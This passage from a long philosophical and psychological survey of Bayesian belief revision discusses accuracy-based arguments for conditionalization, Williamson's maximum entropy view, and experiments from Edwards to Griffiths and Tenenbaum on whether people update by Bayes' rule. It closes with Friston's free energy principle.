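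It also does not follow that a person who has already formed a prior must update it by conditioning when the evidence arrives. Pettigrew and Briggs compare her to someone who buys cinema tickets in the morning and sells them at a small loss in the afternoon. He would certainly have been richer if he had never bought them, but he has only changed his mind, and they see nothing irrational in that. To show that a person who planned to condition must actually do so, one needs a further principle, such as that a person should carry out a plan unless something happens that she had not allowed for.

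Adding the two inaccuracies is also open to question. Pettigrew and Briggs defend it by arguing that accuracy over a lifetime is valuable, but admit that a sceptic could care only about accuracy at each moment. *All About Actual Accuracy Dominance* notes that the person holds both the prior and the plan now, so the sum combines two kinds of attitude held at the same time. That removes the sceptic's objection, but leaves open why the accuracy of a plan should be measured on the same scale as the accuracy of a belief.

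Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, found an error in another part of the theorem, the claim that nothing beats a pair of coherent probabilities and a plan to condition. Suppose a person is certain that a die will land odd. Conditioning puts no limit on what she should believe if it lands even, so she could plan to become certain of face 1 in that case. A plan to give each even face probability 1/3 instead is just as accurate if the die lands odd and more accurate if it lands even, with a squared error of 0.667 rather than 2. Nielsen repairs the argument by requiring that a person plan to be certain of whatever she learns, even if it had prior probability zero. This requirement goes slightly beyond conditioning, which doesn't cover such evidence.

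### A plan over a known partition

The betting argument and both accuracy arguments assume that the person knows beforehand a list of things she might learn, exactly one of which will turn out true, and that she decides in advance how to respond to each. Nielsen assumes such a list but says the assumption is not really defensible philosophically, since evidence need not come in that form.

In the earlier example, a friend says "at most three" whenever that is true and "odd" only when that alone is true. "Odd" and "at most three" overlap, so they do not form a partition. If a listener plans to condition on the face being odd when he says "odd", she gives 1/3 to each odd face, with a squared error of 0.667. But he says "odd" only after a five, so a plan to be certain of five has no error. Her best plan is to condition on his having said "odd". His possible messages, including silence, do form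 a partition. The arguments therefore support conditioning in a larger space that includes the messages and the friend's protocol. A person told "the mean is 4.5" usually lacks such a space, and if she cannot say what else she might have heard, the arguments do not show how she should revise her beliefs.

One way to avoid the list is to judge new probabilities only after the evidence has come in, as Leitgeb and Pettigrew did in 2010. The person calculates expected inaccuracy with her old probabilities as weights, but sums only over the possibilities that her evidence has left open. Conditioning minimises this sum. Pettigrew abandoned the argument, then returned to it in *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023), where the use of this truncated sum is a separate premise.

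This version needs no plan, but it relies heavily on the premise that the old probabilities should weight the sum being minimised. The old probabilities of the possibilities that the evidence leaves open no longer add up to 1. Dividing them by their total does not change what minimises the sum, and it gives the conditioned probabilities. Someone who doubts that the old ratios should survive the evidence will also doubt that the old probabilities should weight the sum. Pettigrew and Briggs similarly question why a person who now has the evidence should consult probabilities that do not take it into account.

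### Where accuracy and relative entropy part

When the evidence makes nothing certain, the favored update depends on which strictly proper measure a person uses. In the earlier example, experience lowers the third of three probabilities, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, to 0.1. Jeffrey's rule then gives the other two 0.5625 and 0.3375, and Leitgeb and Pettigrew's additive rule gives them 0.55 and 0.35. The expected squared error, calculated with the prior probabilities, is 0.6350 for the additive rule and 0.6353 for Jeffrey's. With the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the truth, Jeffrey's rule does better by a similarly small margin.

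The additive rule minimises Euclidean distance, so it does not become conditioning as the third probability goes to zero. Leitgeb and Pettigrew accept this. On their view, a possibility whose probability is lowered to zero stays in the sum as something that might be true, while learning that it is false removes it.

In the 2012 paper *Leitgeb and Pettigrew on Updating*, Levinstein objected that Leitgeb and Pettigrew's rule has absurd results. Suppose a person is 95% sure that the car behind a door is blue rather than red. She gives the existence of ghosts a probability of 0.0005, whatever the colour of the car. The door opens in fairly good light, and she becomes 99% sure that the car is red. The rule raises the probability of "red" by 0.94 and divides the increase equally between "red, and there are ghosts" and "red, and there are no ghosts", so her probability for ghosts jumps to 0.47.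 If she had become certain that the car was red, she would have conditioned, and her probability for ghosts would have stayed at 0.0005.

Leitgeb and Pettigrew can reply that a person may add rigidity to her constraints, which yields Jeffrey's answer. Levinstein considers this ad hoc, because he thinks rigidity should follow from the pursuit of accuracy. He recommends the logarithmic score, which yields Jeffrey's rule without the added constraint. The example refutes the additive rule as a default, since a glimpse of a car should not affect one's belief in ghosts. It refutes squared error only if a person should use her old probabilities to evaluate new ones under a constraint, and she could drop that assumption instead of squared error.

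The accuracy argument supports conditioning when a person learns an event, but it does not support minimum relative entropy updating when she learns a mean. Eva and colleagues showed that the logarithmic score leads to the reversed relative entropy, and that no strictly proper score leads to relative entropy in its usual order. For a fair die, squared error gives the same answers as the chi-squared distance.

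Some philosophers doubt that accuracy can support even the basic rules. *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism* (2021) concludes that some measures in the literature yield conditioning and others yield the probability axioms, but none yields both. Pettigrew and Briggs do derive both from strictly proper measures, so whether accuracy supports conditioning depends on what one requires of it. One might require that learning a truth never make a person less accurate. Suppose she gives faces 1, 3 and 5 of a die probabilities 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, the die shows 1, and she learns that it did not show 5. Conditioning raises her squared error from 1.215 to 1.339, because most of the probability removed from 5 goes to 3. The logarithmic score always improves in such a case. But it depends only on the probability of the true face, so by itself it would give a perfect score to someone who assigned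 probability 1 to every face.

Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, argue against the starting assumption that accuracy is the only thing of value in belief.

### Williamson's case for maximum entropy

Williamson blames conditioning for its disagreements with maximum entropy, whereas most critics who found such disagreements blamed maximum entropy. On his view, whenever a rational person's evidence changes, she works out afresh what constraints it imposes and adopts the distribution with the highest entropy among those that satisfy them, instead of revising her earlier probabilities. He cites a theorem that this method agrees with conditioning when four conditions hold: the new evidence is an event in her original space, the only constraint it imposes is that this event is certain, it is consistent with what she accepted before, and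 the conditioned probabilities still satisfy her earlier constraints. He argues that maximum entropy gives the better answer whenever one of these conditions fails.

Williamson borrows one example from an earlier paper against conditioning. A person knows that Peterson is either Swedish or Norwegian, and gives "Swedish" probability 0.2. She also gives probability 0.2 to the statement that 80% of Scandinavians are Swedes, and thinks that if it is true, Peterson is equally likely to be Swedish or Norwegian. She then learns that it is true. Conditioning raises her probability for "Swedish" to 0.5, while maximum entropy under the constraint that the evidence imposes raises it to 0.8. Williamson rightly calls 0.5 quite wrong, but her prior was already at fault, because it gave "Swedish" only 0.5 on the supposition that 80% of Scandinavians were Swedes. He grants that a principle tying probabilities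 to known frequencies would remove the disagreement. The example therefore shows that conditioning cannot correct a bad prior, which few of its defenders deny.

The condition about earlier constraints fails when a die with a mean of 3.5 lands even, as in the earlier case where it landed odd. Williamson says that if the mean of 3.5 constrains the later probabilities, conditioning must be wrong, and if it does not, the disagreement disappears or falls under another condition. That is correct, but the person must still decide whether the mean still applies after the roll, and for a die she believes fair it plainly does not.

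Williamson's treatment of learning shows a drawback of his method. If a person maximises entropy over the colours of 101 ravens, she still gives the last one probability 1/2 of being black after seeing a hundred black ones. Williamson answers that the hundred ravens also impose the constraint that her probability for the next be close to 1, and he leaves it to statistical inference to determine how close. So she learns only through the step from data to constraint, which is the kind of step that Uffink criticised, and not by maximising entropy. A person who starts with a prior that allows learning and conditions on the hundred ravens gets a definite probability, 101/102 by Laplace's rule, though she has to defend the prior.

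Williamson's method has an advantage when a person withdraws evidence. If she learns that a report was false, she deletes it and maximises entropy again. Someone who conditioned on the report has given it probability 1, and no further conditioning can lower that.

### What conditioning does not cover

The same feature causes a problem when people forget. If someone was certain last year that she saw a die land on three, and she only ever conditions, she must still be certain of it now. But if she has forgotten the result, 1/6 is a sensible probability. A bookmaker who foresaw that she would forget could have sold her a ticket for $120 that pays $120 if the die landed on three, then bought it back a year later for $20. She loses $100 without having reasoned badly, which is further evidence that a sure loss over time does not always reveal a fault. The accuracy arguments do not apply to her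 case, because they compare plans for responding to new evidence, and forgetting brings none.

A different problem arises when a person thinks of a new hypothesis. Suppose she has only ever considered that a die is fair, and after ten throws all land odd, it occurs to her that all its faces might be odd. She had no probability for this hypothesis, so she has nothing to condition. She could extend her space of possibilities and assign the missing probabilities now, but Williamson objects that she could then justify anything. His example is a person who gives a cancer diagnosis probability 1/2, notices that the moon is not made of blue cheese, and then assigns a conditional probability that raises her probability of cancer to 0.99. Williamson proposes extending the space and maximising entropy over it, but her answer then depends on how she lists the new possibilities, as in the payout game.

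The ten throws also illustrate the problem of old evidence, which Glymour raised in 1980. Once evidence has probability 1, conditioning on it changes nothing, so it cannot support a theory that comes later. His best-known example is the orbit of Mercury, which had puzzled astronomers for decades before Einstein's theory explained it. The person with the die should clearly count the ten odd throws in favour of the trick die. She can do this by asking what probability she would have given that hypothesis before the first throw. If the answer is 1/100, the throws multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise its probability to 0.91. This calculation is sensible and uses Bayes' theorem, but it starts from a probability she never held.

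## Whether people revise beliefs this way: experiments from 1966 to 2026

The arguments for conditioning don't depend on whether people do it. Psychologists began to check in the 1960s, and they have since argued over three claims that are easily confused. The first is that people's answers match those of Bayes' rule, at least on average. The second is that people reach their answers by weighing a prior against a likelihood, which is a stronger claim because a cruder method can give the same numbers. The third is that Bayes' rule is the right standard for judging people, whether or not they meet it.

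### Chips from a bag

The psychologist Ward Edwards ran the early experiments at the University of Michigan under a US Air Force contract. *Human Processing of Equivocal Information* (Edwards, 1965) describes one in which the experimenter showed five students ten bags of 100 poker chips. In one version, each bag held either 70 red chips and 30 blue or the reverse, and the students knew how many bags of each type there were. The experimenter chose a bag at random and showed a student twenty chips from it, returning each one before drawing the next. After every chip, the student said how probable each type of bag was.

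Each red chip multiplies the odds for a mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. If the bags are equally likely at first, fifteen red chips and five blue ones make the odds (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1. When Bayes' rule gave a probability above 0.999, the students typically answered between 0.80 and 0.90. Edwards called this conservatism. He found that people revised too much only when the evidence barely favored either bag.

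Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, followed this up with three experiments. Conservatism did not depend on the prior probabilities or on how many chips had been drawn, but it shrank when each chip carried less information. Paying for accuracy made the students' estimates more alike. The payment scheme also mattered, and some of the improvement may be spurious. In an earlier trial that Edwards describes, people whose pay fell in proportion to their error did better than people with no payoff. But absolute error is not a proper scoring rule, so people under such a scheme can expect the most pay by claiming certainty in the more likely hypothesis, which would hide their conservatism without reducing it.

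Edwards found that most students answered much as if they had raised each likelihood ratio to a power below 1 before applying Bayes' theorem. In a study of fifteen students, the power ranged from 0.15 to 0.31 for those who gave probabilities by sharing 100 washers between two pegs, and from 0.17 to 0.76 for those who gave odds. A power of 0.2 turns odds of 4,800 to 1 into 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.84.

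This power is the learning rate from generalised Bayesian updating, and it has the same ambiguity here. A student with a power of 0.2 gives exactly the answers of someone who conditions correctly but thinks the bags are split 54 to 46, so we cannot tell from her answers alone whether she updates badly or doubts what the experimenter told her. If she doubts the experimenter because she thinks some chips have random colours unrelated to the bag, she would need to think this of about four in five. That is a lot of suspicion, though some was justified in the washer study, where the experimenters had prepared the sequences in advance and only pretended to draw them. Edwards also mentions an unpublished experiment in which people chose their own likelihoods and were still conservative. This counts against the idea that people are conservative only because they think the evidence is weaker than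 the experimenter does.

Edwards took Bayes' theorem as the standard without much argument. He concluded that people should judge how strongly each report favours each hypothesis, and that a machine should combine the judgements. He compared the existing method, in which the commander looks at a display and decides, to Alexander the Great's.

### Engineers and lawyers

A few years later the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found people neglecting the prior instead of the evidence (*On the Psychology of Prediction*, 1973). They told 85 people that psychologists had written descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told 86 others that the numbers were reversed. Everyone read the same five descriptions, supposedly chosen at random, and gave the probability that each man was an engineer.

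The design avoids the difficulty with the bags because nobody has to know how strongly a description suggests an engineer. The description's likelihood ratio multiplies the prior odds in both groups, so it cancels when one group's odds are divided by the other's. The result should be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or 5.44, for every description. If the group with the 30% prior says 50%, the group with the 70% prior should say about 84%. The actual averages were 50% and 55%.

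One description, of a man called Dick, contained nothing relevant to his profession. Both groups gave a median probability of 50% that he was an engineer, though the right answers were 30% and 70%. Without any description, people answered 30% and 70%. A fixed discount on prior odds, analogous to Edwards's discount on evidence, cannot explain both results. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge by representativeness, or how closely the description resembles their picture of an engineer, and use the base rate only when they have no description to compare.

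In a second study, people made predictions that conflicted with their own opinions. One group of 69 people estimated that 7% of graduate students were in computer science and 20% in the humanities and education. Another 114 people, all graduate students in psychology, read a sketch of "Tom W.", a tidy, unsociable young man fond of science fiction, which a psychologist had based on tests from his last year at school. More than 95% thought he was more likely to be in computer science than in the humanities and education. Yet the students also estimated that a first guess among nine fields, based on such tests, would be right only 23% of the time.

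Kahneman and Tversky had already written that man "is not Bayesian at all". Their experiments are strong evidence against the claim that people's answers generally match Bayes' rule, but whether the answers about the engineers and lawyers were wrong depends on the descriptions really being a random sample. In *Presentation and Content*, Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) argued that people may not think of them that way, and found that answers came closer to Bayes' rule when participants drew the descriptions themselves. As in the earlier problem of the protocol, someone who suspects that the experimenter picked a description because it sounded like an engineer is right to give the 30 and 70 less weight.

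### Counting instead of calculating

Many textbook problems also give all their numbers as probabilities. In a well-known example, 1% of women at a screening have breast cancer, 80% of women with cancer test positive, and so do 9.6% of women without it. The probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer is 7.8%. In a survey of physicians, 95 out of 100 estimated it at between 70% and 80%.

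*How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) presents the same problem as counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, while 95 of the other 990 also test positive, so 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer. Sixty students in Salzburg worked through fifteen problems of this kind, each in two of four versions. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage counted an answer as Bayesian only if it was right to the nearest percentage point and the written working showed a Bayesian method. Depending on how much detail the problem gave, 46% or 50% of answers qualified with counts, and 16% or 28% with probabilities.

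The result also holds for physicians, not only students. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) found that 46% of physicians' answers were Bayesian when the information came as counts. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015) extended the result to problems with more than two hypotheses or more than one test in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage suggest that the mind evolved to handle frequencies and so is poorly suited to percentages. A simpler explanation is that the counts leave less to calculate. The 8 and the 95 already reflect the base rate, so, as Gigerenzer and Hoffrage point out, a person can ignore the 10 in 1,000 and still get the right answer, 8 out of 103. This is good reasoning and useful to a doctor, but it doesn't require weighing a prior against evidence, so it is weak evidence about whether minds compute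 by Bayes' rule. Even with counts, about half the answers were wrong.

These problems also test Bayes' theorem rather than Bayes' rule. Participants calculate a conditional probability from given figures and never have to revise an opinion of their own. In *Updating* (2012), Zhao, Crupi and colleagues asked some people how probable A would be supposing B was true, and asked others how probable A was after they had learned that B was true. The answers differed substantially, and learning B changed people's judgments more than supposing it did. If that is right, people who learn B do not simply adopt their old conditional probabilities. Adopting them is the step from theorem to rule that Hacking said the axioms do not require.

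### What the Bayesian models got right

By the 1990s some psychologists had begun to ask whether they were judging people by the wrong standard. Their best case was a card puzzle devised by Peter Wason. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 2 and 7. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether a vowel on one side always goes with an even number on the other? The logically correct answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number could break the rule. About 4% of people choose that pair, while 46% choose A and 2.

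Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, treat card selection as an experiment. A person compares the hypothesis that the rule holds with the hypothesis that letters and numbers are unrelated, giving each probability 1/2. She prefers the card she expects to reduce her uncertainty most, as measured by Shannon entropy. Their everyday example is the rule that people who eat tripe feel sick. If few people eat tripe and few feel sick, questioning someone who feels well is nearly useless, because he almost certainly has not eaten tripe.

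The next table gives the expected reduction in bits. In the "rare" column, one person in ten eats tripe, and one in ten of those who do not eat it feels sick anyway. In the "common" column both figures are one in two. The last column gives the share of 845 people, in 34 published versions of the puzzle, who chose the matching card.

| Person to question | Matching card | Rare | Common | Chosen by |
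|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has eaten tripe | A | 0.76 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Feels sick | 2 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Feels well | 7 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 25% |
| Has not eaten tripe | K | 0 | 0 | 16% |

The "rare" column ranks the cards in the same order as people do. In the "common" column, the best two cards are A and 7, the ones a logician would choose. So whether people look irrational on this puzzle depends on the standard and, under the Bayesian standard, on how rare they think vowels and even numbers are. But half of all digits are even, which isn't rare. Oaksford and Chater reply that people approach the cards with a habit suited to everyday causes, which are mostly rare. That may be true, but it needs separate evidence. In *Probabilistic Effects in Data Selection*, Oaksford, Chater and Grainger (1999) varied the probabilities in four experiments. In the first, with 128 people, the effects were only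 partly consistent with the model.

Critics also objected to measuring information by the fall in entropy. If a person is 75% sure of a hypothesis and the evidence takes her to 50%, her entropy rises by 0.19 bits, so by this measure she has lost information even though she learned something. Oaksford and Chater (1996), in *Rational explanation of the selection task*, answered by using the relative entropy from the old probabilities to the new ones, which is never negative and is 0.21 bits in this example. Averaged over the possible results, it equals the expected fall in entropy, so the predictions for the cards do not change.

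We can infer little about any one person from the order of the averages. *The Wason Selection Task*, a meta-analysis of hundreds of experiments, found that people do not choose each card independently of the others, and that this rules out several theories that assume they do. Oaksford and Chater themselves say that a good fit gives only a framework for describing behaviour, and they do not claim that people carry out the calculation.

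A test is cleaner if the modeller cannot choose the prior. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked two groups of undergraduates, 208 and 142, to make predictions such as how much a film would take in all if it had taken $10 million so far, or how long an 18-year-old man they met would live. Each student answered each question for only one of five starting numbers.

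The priors came from public records, including the takings of 5,302 films, official life tables and the terms of 2,150 members of Congress. For the likelihood, Griffiths and Tenenbaum assumed that one is equally likely to come across a film or a man at any point in its run or his life. The prediction was the median of the posterior, and its form depends on the subject. A film's likely total is about 1.5 times its takings so far, while a man of 18 and a man of 39 should both expect to live to about 75. A single prior for every subject, proportional to 1/t as in Jaynes's argument about unknown rates, would always double the observed number, and so imply that a man of 61 will live to 122.

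The median answers for life spans, film takings, film lengths, poems and terms in Congress were indistinguishable from the predictions. For marriages, 52% of people answered "forever", and Griffiths and Tenenbaum dropped the question. Students overestimated the reigns of pharaohs. When 35 other students guessed the length of a typical reign, their median guess was 30 years, and a prior with that median fits the answers well. For a pharaoh already 11 years on the throne, it predicts about 12 more years, while the historical prior predicts 6. Griffiths and Tenenbaum had no agreed prior for time spent on hold, so they inferred one from the answers, and the fit there is therefore no evidence that people revise beliefs this way.

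These are medians of many answers. A reply, *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?*, showed that the group could do this well even if each person remembered just two examples, such as two films, and made a crude guess from them. The original study is good evidence that people's answers match Bayes' rule on average when they know the subject, but it does not show that any of them had the whole distribution in mind.

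### Could any behaviour fail to fit?

In 2011 Matt Jones and Bradley Love attacked what they called Bayesian Fundamentalism, and in 2012 Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis compared many Bayesian models to just-so stories. Both pairs complained that a modeller who can freely choose the prior and the likelihood can fit whatever people do. *Is everyone Bayes?* (2011) sketches a proof that, without limits on priors, likelihoods and utilities, all behaviour is consistent with Bayesian rationality.

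For example, a person who thinks a die is fair might hear that it landed odd, then give face 1 probability 1/2 and faces 3 and 5 probability 1/4 each. This looks like a mistake, since conditioning on the die landing odd gives each of these faces 1/3. But a modeller can suppose that she thinks her informant is twice as likely to say "odd" after a one as after a three or a five, and conditioning then gives exactly her answer. This uses Diaconis and Zabell's construction for a purpose they did not intend.

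The complaint has a limit, though. If someone has measured a person's prior and her responses to every message she might receive, the averaging requirement applies, and no choice of likelihoods can justify her probability for a six rising whichever message comes. The experiments with bags, engineers and film takings all restrict the modeller by fixing the likelihoods, cancelling them or taking the prior from records. The card puzzle restricts the modeller much less, so the complaint has force there.

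Chater, Goodman and colleagues, in *The imaginary fundamentalists*, reply that nobody holds the view under attack, and that the field already studies mental processes, looks closely at the environment and compares rival models. *Enlightenment grows from fundamentals* (2011) agrees that models should include mental processes, but calls the division into fundamentalists and enlightened researchers false. *Post hoc rationalism in science* extends Jones and Love's criticism to any theory that calls behaviour optimal only after the data are in. Some Bayesians do make a claim about mental processes. Gopnik, in *Probabilistic models as theories of children's minds*, proposes that Bayesian inference is one mechanism by which children learn causal models of the world.

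A more recent family of theories makes the claim about mental processes testable by predicting particular errors. They hold that the mind cannot calculate a posterior but can draw samples from it, as one might imagine a few ways an evening could go. In a version that Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater published in 2020, a person judges a probability by counting how many of a few samples fit, then moves the estimate towards one half to correct for the small number of samples. Laplace's rule of succession can serve as the correction.

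This account fits the bag experiments well. If the correct probability is 0.999, three samples give 0.80 on average and eight give 0.90, which is the range of Edwards's students. The account also predicts how much a person's answers will vary, which fixed powers do not. With five samples, a person asked the same question repeatedly will almost always say 0.86 when the right answer is 0.999, but will vary by about 0.16 either way when it is 0.5.

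This explanation relies on a weaker idea of rationality. Someone who thinks a coin toss is 80% likely to land heads, and bets on whatever a single sample from that belief suggests, wins 68% of the time instead of the 80% they would win by always betting on heads. Defenders can answer that sampling takes time and one sample is often enough. But then they are calling a compromise between accuracy and effort rational, and other low-effort methods could also count as rational.

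### When the evidence is uncertain

Conditioning and relative entropy give different results only when the new information is not an event, and most of these experiments used events. In *Updating beliefs in light of uncertain evidence* (2010), Zhao and Osherson tested the rigidity that Jeffrey's rule assumes, which they call invariance. In one experiment, people gave estimates for Jeffrey's example of a cloth seen by candlelight. In another, they judged two more scenarios, one where invariance seemed justified and one where it did not. The answers roughly conformed to Jeffrey's principle.

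Rough agreement with Jeffrey's rule is weak evidence that people follow it, as work on inferences about animals suggests. Suppose people are told that there is an 80% chance that falcons have a certain artery, and are asked how likely robins are to have it. If a person thinks robins have it with probability 0.7 if falcons do and 0.1 if they do not, Jeffrey's rule gives 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. Someone who ignores the less probable possibility gets 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and an experiment on a few dozen people could not tell the two apart. If the 0.1 is changed to 0.6, the answers are 0.68 and 0.56, which are easier to distinguish. In several studies of this kind, the rule approximated average judgements in some cases, but a closer analysis suggested that people attend mainly to the more probable possibility.

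Even if people followed Jeffrey's rule perfectly, that would not show that they minimize relative entropy, because minimizing other distances gives the same rule. To tell the distances apart, an experimenter has to give people news about an average or a conditional probability, and even then the differences are small. For a die with a mean of 4.5, relative entropy and the Hellinger distance differ by only about 0.02 on the probability of a six. That is too small to detect when people answer 0.85 and the right answer is 0.999. Van Fraassen's audiences mostly left Judy Benjamin's probability for Blue at 1/2, which is evidence against relative entropy as a description of ordinary judgement, though not from a controlled experiment.

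A better test would check whether a probability rises or falls, rather than its exact value. The experimenter could use the earlier case of a friend who will announce a mean of either 2.5 or 4.5, and ask people for the probability of "one or six" before and after the announcement. If the probability rose whichever mean the friend announced, that would fit relative entropy and rule out conditioning.

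### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has made the largest claim for relative entropy in the study of the mind. Since the mid-2000s he has argued that the brain keeps a quantity called free energy low. Free energy is the total penalty that Bayes' rule minimises, F(P) = D(P, B) − log m. Here P stands for the probabilities that the brain's state encodes, B for the correct posterior, and m for the probability of the sensory data under the brain's model of the world. Since the relative entropy D is never negative, F is an upper bound on −log m, which measures how improbable, or "surprising", the data are. The brain can lower F by perceiving, which moves P towards B, or by acting to bring in data that its model makes more probable.

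If P could be any distribution, perception would be conditioning. Friston's followers usually assume that the brain can encode only a simple family of distributions. Suppose a person learns that two fair dice are either both odd or both even, so that each case has probability 1/2. If her brain can hold only independent beliefs about the two dice, any uncertainty about whether either die is odd or even gives some probability to a mismatch, which makes F infinite. She then minimizes F by being certain of "both odd" or, equally well, by being certain of "both even". A sampling account predicts that she will waver between the two. Experiments can tell overconfidence from wavering, so they can count against a version of the theory that specifies which family the brain uses.

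Experiments cannot so easily count against the free energy principle, because a wrong prediction in one experiment refutes only one choice of family of distributions or one model of the world, and another choice may fit. Friston accepts this and compares the principle to Hamilton's principle of stationary action in physics, which nobody tests directly. The comparison is fair up to a point, but physicists accept Hamilton's principle because particular equations of motion derived from it predicted new measurements. The free energy principle needs the same kind of success from particular models of particular brains.
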